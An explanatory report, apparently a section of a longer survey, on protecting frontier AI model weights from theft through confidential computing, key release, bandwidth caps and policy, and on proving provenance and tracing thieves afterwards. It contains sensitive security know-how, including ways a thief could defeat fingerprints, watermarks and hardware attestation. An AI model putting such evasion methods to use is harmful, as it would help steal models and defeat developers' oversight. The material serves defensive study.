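Anthropic says it already uses the outbound bandwidth controls described earlier, along with measures such as two-person approval for access to weights. Its confidential computing system was still in development in June 2025, and the company said it was too early to predict what designs the research would produce.

The attestation in that system would come from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in the server. Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor because it had not yet settled how to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator.

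Anthropic also mentioned two possible additions: a further bandwidth limit on servers that hold readable weights, and a rule that the loader runs the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The signature rule could help even if nobody stole the weights, because an intruder on the inference server couldn't use the model without its safeguards.

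In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure for advanced AI, OpenAI called for accelerators that could prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until the weights reached the chip. It presented this as a goal for the industry, not as a protection it already had. Confidential computing had only become possible on GPUs in 2023, according to elsiejang1, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have since extended encryption to the links between GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 listed only broad categories of the company's own protections: access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring. Some of these could involve special hardware, but the descriptions are too general to tell.

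Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level, based on RAND's levels, for each dangerous ability a model might have. The highest level in the February 2025 version was SL4, for a model that could automate the work of AI researchers. RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing, but the recommendations are targets and don't show what Google has installed.

Meta and xAI have been less specific. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft where technically feasible and commercially practicable. Theft isn't an issue for the models Meta releases openly, because anyone can download their weights. In August 2025, xAI set its standard at stopping a motivated attacker without state backing. RAND recommends hardware protection against much more capable attackers.

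These statements are more than a year old, and the companies' practices have probably changed since. Most of the published frameworks also don't specify whether the company uses a hardware gate, and a company can meet a goal such as "prevent theft by criminals" with or without one.

If a developer said it used confidential computing, readers would still need to know which mode it used to judge who could reach the weights. Nvidia offers one mode for AI labs that run their own dedicated hosts. It shuts out the owner of the infrastructure, such as a cloud company, but not the lab's own host software or administrators, so an intruder who took over that software might reach the weights. Nvidia's other two modes put the model in a confidential virtual machine or a similar container, which also shuts out the host's software if the operator sets it up correctly. A developer would need one of these,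 or a design of its own, to protect weights from its own administrators.

Outside firms such as Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, do some checking. When Irregular announced its joint paper with Anthropic, it still called confidential computing an "emerging security mechanism" for weights. But the public can't use private assessments to compare companies or see what the testers failed to break.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance, just ahead of the secure weight module. They ranked specifications for top-tier attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular would profit from both, but the rankings are consistent with the lack of public evidence. Gekker and colleagues conclude that companies and governments have not yet adopted "systematic, sustainable practices" for AI security.

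### Nvidia's design for customers' servers

A developer has much less control over a server in a customer's building than over one in its own. Nvidia's *Introduction* to a reference architecture for deployments on customers' servers compares three ways to provide a model. An online service keeps the weights with the developer, but customers must send out their data. Releasing an open model lets customers keep their data in-house but gives everyone the weights. Nvidia claims that the third option, confidential computing, can protect both the weights and the data.

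A reference architecture is a detailed design that other companies can follow, so publishing one doesn't show that anyone uses it. Nvidia names the software companies Canonical and Fortanix as partners in its example system, but it doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the design.

The design relies on the key release described earlier to stop the customer from reading the weights. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the developer also delivers an encrypted virtual machine with the software to run the model. Every program that handles readable weights or intermediate results has to be inside the protected area.

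Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the responsibilities among several parties:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not be able to access |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, software in the virtual machine, rules for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and logs |
| Customer | Data sent to the model, destination of the answers, logging | Readable weights and keys |
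| Server operator | Machines, networks, starting and stopping the service | Readable weights, keys and decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Attestation checks, approved measurements, the key service | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

The customer and the server operator may be the same company. The key-release authority should be independent of both, because a customer that could edit the list of approved measurements could approve its own altered software and receive the key.

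This arrangement would stop an ordinary administrator from copying the weights off a disk or out of the host's memory. Nvidia does not claim that it protects against side-channel attacks, physical attacks, flaws in the model-serving software or a compromised key-release administrator. A customer has many chances to try several of these attacks, because it has the server and can send the model any input while looking for a bug. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* makes the developer responsible for securing the virtual machine's software.

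In its introduction, Nvidia promises the developer "exclusive control of model weights". These exclusions make that claim too strong, and a buyer could also miss them. Nvidia publishes a second version of the design for Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many servers. The *Limitations and Open Questions* page for that version, last updated in June 2026, lists only limits on the supported software and server settings.

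### Gemini on isolated servers

Google Distributed Cloud offers Gemini commercially on Nvidia Blackwell systems, which customers can buy through Google or another seller. The service can run on anything from a single server to hundreds of racks, and customers can choose a connected version or an air-gapped one (cut off from outside networks). Nvidia says the service is intended for public bodies, healthcare providers and financial companies whose rules on data had kept them from using Gemini in the cloud. Cirrascale also advertises fully air-gapped Gemini deployments.

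Blackwell's confidential computing is the main stated barrier to copying the weights. Nvidia says it lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access and tampering, and keeps customers' prompts and fine-tuning data private. Google also manages the service, which may give it more control over the machines than a company that only sells software would have.

Air-gapping helps keep outside attackers away but makes it harder to control what the customer does with the weights. An isolated server can't contact a key service at Google, so a trusted component in the customer's own building would have to hold the key or approve its release.

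The server also can't download the latest list of approved firmware. Nvidia's design for air-gapped sites has operators store the reference values in advance. If researchers later found a flaw in an approved version, the site could go on accepting that version until someone brought in an update. If an attacker extracted an attestation key and Google wanted to block it, the site could likewise go on accepting the key until it was updated.

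The interposer attacks described earlier are also a concern here, because Blackwell's protection depends on the server's CPU. Nobody has reported such an attack on a Gemini system, and Google may use seals, inspections or other measures to make one difficult.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed an open standard for these deployments. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a signed file that identifies a model's weights and sets the conditions for decrypting them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said "WCM protects the model from the customer", according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

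WCM releases the key much as the reference design described earlier does, but adds rules about who sets the conditions and how long permission lasts. Siddique explains these rules in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign the manifest, which lists the approved versions of the serving software and specifies whether the GPU must provide an attestation as well as the CPU. Once the customer's server has the key, it must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the server must stop running the model and erase the key.

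The renewal step lets the developer end access when a contract expires or someone finds a flaw, but it works only if the approved software enforces the expiry date. A customer who has already extracted the key can decrypt a copy of the weights and ignore that date. An air-gapped site would also need a local key service or some other way to renew access.

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration instead runs the key service and the model server as ordinary software in one process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's example, the key service released the key to an approved version of the software and withheld it from a changed version. This shows that the rule works as written, but not that the hardware would keep the weights secret.

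The standard's 91 public test cases use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification, and says that a demonstration in Python can't show that a real server has erased its memory.

WCM also has the limits of attestation described earlier. Siddique warns that it doesn't make approved software safe, and Help Net Security notes that it can't detect signatures made with a stolen key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. WCM could make it easier for developers and customers to agree on rules and check them, but it adds no new physical protection. It is a developer preview, still some way from being an established standard.

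### Protection on rented servers

Other companies offer similar protection to developers who rent servers. In March, Corvex (2026) announced early availability of Secure Model Weights, which uses Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with Intel's TDX and lets the developer keep control of the key. Corvex claims that readable weights exist only in GPU memory and never in the server's main memory. That would be stricter than the usual Nvidia procedure, in which software in the confidential virtual machine handles readable weights before sending them to the GPU. Corvex also calls the protection "a certainty", which seems to conflict with Nvidia's own list of exclusions.

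Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses trusted execution environments to host models for customers. Its *Security Model* presents this mainly as a way to protect customers' data from the infrastructure provider and others involved in the service. Confidential computing may therefore spread more because customers want to protect their data than because developers want to protect their weights. The same hardware can protect both, but a service designed for privacy may still let the model's developer or the host's staff access the weights.

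### What governments ask for

The European Union has come closest to asking for a hardware control. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not specify the technology. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, including encryption keys held in a TPM and confidential computing while the weights are in use.

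Confidential computing is closer to a default than a strict requirement, because developers who sign the code can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and can try to show that it does in another way.

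The US government has started with guidance. Its AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. NIST's computer security staff and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on the draft together. The guidance is voluntary for companies and does not bind national security systems.

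Guo and Tomlinson recommend considering several of the controls described above. They present confidential computing and hardware roots of trust (components such as a TPM that check software before it runs) as useful protections for models and data. They mention that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, and they want a person to give final approval for critical actions. But they don't set a maximum rate for outbound data or a test that a confidential computing product must pass. They also leave the building, the supply chain and staff vetting to a separate project.

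The draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres currently lack established security standards of their own. A government customer could eventually write such guidelines into its contracts, which would give them more force than a voluntary publication. For now, a developer could follow the draft without installing a gate or an outbound cap.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is a binding law that explicitly covers model weights. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff. Developers choose which measures to use, so they can comply with only software controls and staff procedures.

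## After a theft, could a developer prove that a model is its own?

None of these controls is certain to stop a theft, so a developer may come to suspect that someone else is running its model. It could then use a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. How much the test can prove depends on what the developer can see. If the thief publishes the weights, or a court orders access to them, the developer can compare them with its own. If the suspect model is only available through a chat service or an API, the developer has to judge it by its answers. If the thief uses the model in secret, the developer may have nothing to test.

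### Comparing weights: Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released a language model called Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba had already published. The dispute shows how hard it is to prove where a model came from, although nobody had stolen secret weights.

The group's paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compares four tables of weights in each layer of the two models:

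1. For each table, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers spread.
2. They listed these values layer by layer and rescaled each list to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two models' lists. A correlation of 1 means that the values rise and fall together exactly.

The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models known to derive from one another also matched closely, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design to a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen2.5-14B in the same way and then continued training it.

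Huawei denied this the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code (Zhang, 2025). Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it reused the weights.

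The correlation is suspicious but far from proof. Models within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues attribute such similarities partly to shared training methods, so two companies with similar methods might get similar curves. Each list has only a few dozen numbers, one per layer, and smooth curves of that length can easily resemble each other.

The comparison also included too few models to establish an error rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and even if none of those pairs had given a false match, the true false-positive rate could still be over 4 percent. Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu as evidence that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion further tokens, but this assumes the accusation is true.

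A similar dispute in South Korea ended more clearly. On 1 January 2026, the head of the start-up Psionic AI claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. His evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' "LayerNorm" weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification, Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*.

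A similarity that high can be weak evidence that two models are related. LayerNorm weights rescale the numbers passing through a model, and many of them may be close to 1. Two unrelated lists of numbers, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, have a cosine similarity (a common measure of likeness) of about 96 percent.

### A test with a known error rate

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes a test that gives an exact p-value, the probability that an independently trained model would match at least as well.

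The test uses the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, which all do the same kind of calculation with different weights. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, so their order is an accident of the random numbers from which training started. Further training changes the units but normally leaves them in the same order. The test works as follows:

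1. It compares every unit in a layer of one model with every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. It measures how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*h*(*h*² − 1))

4. It converts *r* to a p-value and combines the p-values from all the layers.

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. If the units are in the same order, *r* is 1. If the models are unrelated, *r* is close to 0, and with 10,000 units it would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance.

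Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original model.

A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate tables of weights, so anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both tables in the same way. The second version pairs up the units twice, once using each table, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

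This version doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should be. It still detected the relationship after Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of a model's 32 main calculation blocks from scratch. It also works on pruned models, from which a developer has removed some layers or units. For example, it identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had become layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It found shared parts in two models with different architectures, too.

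Neither version of the test detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random initial weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. The test is therefore useful for proving theft, because it distinguishes copied weights from imitated behaviour.

The weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are both public, so a test of this kind, perhaps adapted to Pangu's different architecture, would be a better way to settle that dispute. For secret models, both sides would have to give their weights to a trusted examiner, who would also need to protect them from theft.

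### What the test shows about Miqu

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted the model Miqu-1-70B online. Users found that it performed about as well as or better than Mistral's best open model and suspected a leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

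Mistral had built Miqu from Meta's Llama 2, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* explains. A year later, Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Comparisons between Llama 2 and two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values of 0.54 and 0.57.

This is overwhelming evidence that Miqu derives from Llama 2, but it doesn't show that Miqu belonged to Mistral. Anyone could have trained a model from Llama 2, and comparing that model with Mistral's would also have given a tiny p-value. Mensch's statement settled who owned Miqu. Without it, Mistral would have had to show that Miqu was closer to its own unpublished version than to Llama 2, or that it contained Mistral's watermark.

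A developer that trained its model from scratch and never released the weights would have a much stronger case, because no shared base model could explain the match.

### Planted answers and watermarks

If a developer can see only a suspect model's answers, it can look for a fingerprint it planted before the theft. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025), the fingerprint is a set of secret questions to which the model gives unusual answers. The developer chooses each answer by listing the possible next tokens from most to least likely, skipping those that make up the top 80 percent of the probability, and picking at random from the next three. It then trains the model to give that answer. The answers are sensible but uncommon, so training the model to give them does little damage.

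An unrelated model can match each secret choice at most a third of the time on average. If the developer asks *M* questions, picks each answer from *k* options and accuses anyone whose model matches more than *m* times, the false-positive rate is at most:

exp(−(2 ÷ *M*) × (*m* − *M* ÷ *k*)²)

With 100 questions, three options and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

The researchers planted 24,576 such answers in a model with 8 billion weights without significantly reducing its performance. After ordinary fine-tuning, 77 percent of the planted answers survived in a test with 1,024, and over 60 percent survived in a test with 8,192. A developer needs many planted answers because each check reveals the questions used, and the suspect can then block them. At 100 questions per check, 24,576 would be enough for about 245 checks.

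The main weakness of fingerprinting is that a thief who runs the model as a service also controls the answers it returns. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten schemes relying only on a model's answers, with success rates of 65 to 100 percent. *iSeal* (2025) claims to verify ownership every time under attacks that reduce the success rate of earlier methods to zero, but this result comes from its own tests.

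A developer can also train its model to memorise selected texts, then check whether a suspect model gives them unusually high probabilities. *EverTracer* (2025) takes this approach. It needs access to token probabilities, which many services don't provide, and its tests of pruning and merging (combining the weights of several models) covered only a few cases.

Watermarks leave a statistical pattern in the text a model generates. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If half the tokens are green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The chance of it containing as many as 130 is about 1 in 90,000.

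The serving software usually adds this pattern while it picks each token, so a thief who runs the weights with other software leaves it out. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the watermark into the weights, but fine-tuning often destroys it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports a more durable version that appears only in certain kinds of answers. It measured detection over five attempts per model, too few to establish a low error rate.

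A dishonest company could also claim someone else's model. Some fingerprinting methods search a finished model for strange inputs that produce a chosen answer, and *iSeal* warns that anyone with access to the API could find similar inputs and claim ownership. A developer can protect itself against such claims by giving a neutral party an encrypted record of its fingerprints before it deploys the model.

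### Testing for the order of the training data

A developer that put no identifying mark in its model can still use its training records. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this difference to test whether a suspect model came from the developer's.

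The developer takes a random sample of its training texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It divides this by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others. It then calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the order in which it trained its own model on the texts. The test gives an exact p-value if the developer shuffled the texts before training, because an independent model can then match the order only by chance, even if it trained on the same data.

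The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 would be about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily happen by chance, but with a million texts it would be about ten standard deviations from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 Pythia models and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo models. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who avoided detection this way would lose much of the model's value. The test also worked on a model that had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, although it required 256 million tokens of queries.

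It also showed that one widely used Pythia model was mislabelled. The model matched the training order of a different dataset from the one named in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

A developer can still test a service that returns only text, though it is harder. The developer can give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues with the next token of that text. With 3 million such prompts, Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. They estimated that a typical test through an API would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of a small OpenAI model. That is trivial for a developer, but a thief might notice or block millions of unusual queries.

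The developer must also reveal some of its training data if it wants outsiders to check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the training data's order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Comparing the answers of two models

Other tests need neither planted answers nor training records. The simplest counts how often two models continue a text with the same token. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that this test can give a false positive. Two Pythia models trained separately on similar data agreed about 80 percent of the time, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version only 77 percent of the time. The test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ for the two independent models, which would have looked like strong evidence of copying.

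Newer tests change a question slightly and compare how the two models' answers change. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, report that their version outperforms earlier tests that need no training. They tested it on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models and variants built from seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other methods. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which takes a similar approach, still had difficulty distinguishing models from the same family.

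Researchers usually score these tests by how often a related pair of models ranks above an unrelated one. A high score doesn't show that false matches are rare at a particular threshold. The LeaFBench benchmark also counts distilled models as related, so a match on this kind of test could mean that a rival trained its model on the original's outputs without copying the weights.

The table compares the main methods. "Probably" marks an inference from how the method works.

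| Method | False-positive rate | After fine-tuning | After pruning or merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Exact, or close to it in the second version | Very reliable | Second version finds pruned and shared layers | Doesn't detect it |
| Planted answers | Has an upper limit | 60 to 77% of answers survived | Limited evidence | Probably doesn't detect it |
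| Order of training data | Exact | Usually works | Worked on averaged fine-tunes | Probably doesn't detect it |
| Similarity of answers | Estimated from other models | Varies | Varies | May detect it |

### False accusations

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations when a developer tests many models. If a test has a 1 percent false-positive rate and the developer runs it on 10,000 unrelated public models, the test will flag about 100 of them.

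Suppose the search also includes one stolen copy, and that the test is certain to detect it. The probability that any particular flagged model is the stolen one is roughly 1 ÷ (1 + *N* × α), where *N* is the number of unrelated models and α is the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Expected false accusations | Chance that a flagged model is the stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
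| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 99% |

A developer that searches 10,000 models therefore needs a false-positive rate of around one in a million. The hidden-unit test easily achieves this, and so do 100 planted answers if enough of them survive. The training-order test can achieve it with enough queries, but the $179 version typically gives a p-value just below 0.001, so it could flag up to ten innocent models. The similarity tests can't support an accusation on their own after such a search, though they could be a cheap way to choose which models to examine more carefully.

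The threshold can be less strict if the developer already has reason to suspect a particular model, such as evidence of a break-in at its own data centre. But even a tiny p-value only rules out coincidence, and the models could still match because they share an ancestor, as with Miqu, or because a customer had permission to use the developer's model.

### Marking each copy differently

A developer that gives copies of its model to several customers or data centres can put a different mark in each. If a copy leaks, the mark identifies where it came from, but this doesn't help if the thief takes the unmarked original. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model had a watermark, but did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer.

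One way to mark a copy is to raise some weights and lower others by a tiny amount, following a secret pattern. To check a leaked copy, the developer subtracts the original weights and tests whether the differences follow the pattern. A thief can try to hide the pattern by adding random noise. If the mark changes *n* weights by an amount *e* and the noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the pattern stands out by about √*n* × *e* ÷ *s* standard deviations. With noise ten times as large as the mark, a pattern in 100 weights stands out by only one standard deviation, too little to detect, but a pattern in a million weights stands out by 100. A thief can therefore hide a mark in a small number of weights fairly easily, but hiding one in many weights takes more noise, which might also damage the model.

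Two holders who work together can do better by subtracting one copy from the other to find exactly which weights carry different marks, then scrambling those weights. Planted answers are also vulnerable to holders working together, because they can put each question to all their copies and withhold the answer when the copies disagree.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues partly solved this problem by giving each planted answer to a random selection of copies. They simulated 2,048 copies, each with about 24 percent of the 2,048 planted answers. Three colluding holders would have about 29 answers in common, which they couldn't detect by comparing their copies because all three would agree. An innocent holder's copy would contain only about seven of those 29, so the developer could tell who was involved. In the simulations, this method identified at least one of three colluders almost every time.

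Under the researchers' formula, the number of answers needed to guarantee an identification grows in proportion to 2ᴷ × *K*ᴷ⁺¹, where *K* is the number of colluders, so five colluders require roughly 770 times as many answers as three. They argue that large groups are unlikely because running *K* copies for every question costs *K* times as much.

That argument doesn't apply if the colluders merge their copies into one model. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model. Simple marks were not enough to trace a leak when holders averaged their weights or took different layers from different copies. A holder could also leak an earlier version with weaker marks. The study also notes that colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught, which may deter some.

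*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to prevent merging by marking image generators so that a combination of several copies no longer works. This would stop colluders from using the merged model, but the method is not for language models.

### A model used in secret

A government could run a stolen model on an isolated network to write software or analyse intelligence. The developer could not inspect the weights or query the model, so none of the tests above would help unless someone leaked the weights.

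If the thief publishes text from the model, such as social media posts, the developer may be able to use it to test whether the model is its own. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods. One looks in the text for phrases from the training data and checks whether they come mostly from texts seen late in training. Even on text from an unmodified model, it needed over a million tokens to give fairly low p-values, far more than most accounts post.

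The other method needs much less text. The developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspicious text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight model and 640 tokens, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but in a quarter of the trials it was 0.06 or higher.

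RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Repeating 1 percent of that run would cost about $780,000 per copy, so a large developer could afford several copies. But in the tests with small models, the method stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned the model on about 1 percent as many texts as the original training used. Rewriting the text with another model would probably also weaken the evidence.

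## After a theft, could the thief be identified?

A provenance test can link a stolen model to its developer, but it can't identify the person who stole it. For that, investigators have to start from the developer's own systems and establish:

1. whether weights left, when, and how much of the file
2. which path they took, such as the main network, a management network or a stolen drive
3. whose credentials opened that path, and whether the owner of the credentials was the one using them
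4. whom the thief was working for

Machine records are most useful for showing that data left a system and how it left. They are less useful for linking an account to a person, and are rarely enough to link that person to a government.

The records also have to go back far enough to cover the theft. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. A developer that keeps logs for only 90 days might no longer have any from the time of the theft when it starts investigating.

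### Evidence from the hardware controls

Each time a key service releases the key to the weights, it can record the time, the requesting account, the identity of the chip and the measurements of its software. The log lists every machine that could have decrypted the weights through the normal procedure. Investigators would naturally start with any unfamiliar chip on the list.

A thief with an attestation key extracted from a genuine CPU, as in the TEE.fail attack, could make an ordinary computer appear in the log as that CPU. But the forged entry would still identify one particular chip, and the manufacturer might be able to find out who bought it. If the chip belonged to the developer, the log might show it in two places at once.

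Attestation logs can also help date a break-in. If a server's firmware had the approved hash when it started on 3 March and a different one on 17 March, someone changed it between those dates. An attack that doesn't alter the measured software, such as one that exploits a bug in an approved program, leaves no such trace.

If a gate or outbound cap counts bytes, investigators can check the software's records against that count. Suppose a server may send out only bare tokens, and its software logged 10 billion of them in a month. At 4 bytes each, that is 40 gigabytes. If the counter on the link shows 65 gigabytes, 25 gigabytes are unaccounted for. If the gate saved its count every minute, investigators also know when the extra data left. A thief who hid the weights in the wording of the model's answers would leave no such gap, because the stolen data would be inside tokens that the software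 had logged. Investigators would then have to test saved answers against the model using the verification methods described earlier.

Network hashes would help investigators establish what the traffic contained. The Secure Gateway Device described earlier could supply these hashes, although Cankaya and colleagues designed it for treaty inspections. The inspectors timestamp hashes of traffic in both directions, and the operator stores the traffic itself, along with the keys to any encrypted sessions. If someone later alters the stored traffic, it no longer matches the hashes. The hashes also reveal deletions, but not what was deleted.

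A low cap on outbound traffic makes it practical to keep a copy of everything that leaves a Weight Enclave, even for years. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, an enclave sends out less than 4 terabytes in a year, which fits on a single hard drive. Storing all the traffic on an ordinary network is expensive, because a fully used 100-gigabit link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day in each direction.

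### Keeping the records from an intruder

An intruder who controls a host can usually edit the logs on it. Key services, gates and gateways can keep their records elsewhere, but a careful thief would try to change those too. Developers can make this difficult by combining several standard methods:

- The device signs each entry with a key that the host can't read.
- Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.
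- The device regularly sends its latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor. Without this step, someone who stole the signing key could rebuild the whole chain.
- A data diode carries copies of the log to a separate server, where an intruder on the sending side can't delete them.

At one 32-byte hash a minute, the outside hashes use less than 5 bits per second, which fits under even a very strict bandwidth cap.

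These methods protect only what the device has already recorded. An intruder who takes over the device can write false entries from then on, or stop it from recording anything. A release approved by two corrupt employees would look the same in the log as a legitimate one, though investigators could find their names there.

### What a sealed machine hides from investigators

Investigators normally copy a compromised computer's memory before anyone switches it off, because some malware exists only there. If they copy the memory of a confidential virtual machine from the host, they get encrypted data, and the key disappears when the virtual machine stops. Security software on the host can't inspect the virtual machine either. A secure weight module that erases its memory when someone opens the case could also erase evidence of how an attacker got in.

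The developer has to deal with this before an incident. It could have the approved software send out signed reports of events such as each program start, crash and large transfer. It could also build in a mode that lets investigators read the memory after several people approve. But this mode would create a new way to read the weights, which an attacker would try to use.

Replaying the session might be safer. If the developer had saved every input and made the model's calculations exactly repeatable, investigators could run the same inputs on an isolated machine and inspect that machine's memory instead. This could reproduce an attack that began with a malicious prompt, but probably not one that relied on timing or on a probe in the original server.

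### From an account to a person

News reports from September to early December 2026 described no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a developer may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not leading cyber powers. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

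The known cases therefore involve older models or other kinds of secrets. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Because Meta had sent the files out deliberately, a record of data leaving its network would not have identified the leaker. Anyone with an approved copy could have posted it or had it taken by someone else. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files had already spread. The company doesn't appear to have publicly named the person responsible. If Meta had put a different mark in each copy, it might have been able to narrow the search.

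Ordinary physical evidence can be more useful than any log. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The room had no camera when someone planted the device, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed an engineer near the room nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint described in Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him within about ten days of the discovery. These are allegations, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights. The complaint gives no reason for the recordings.

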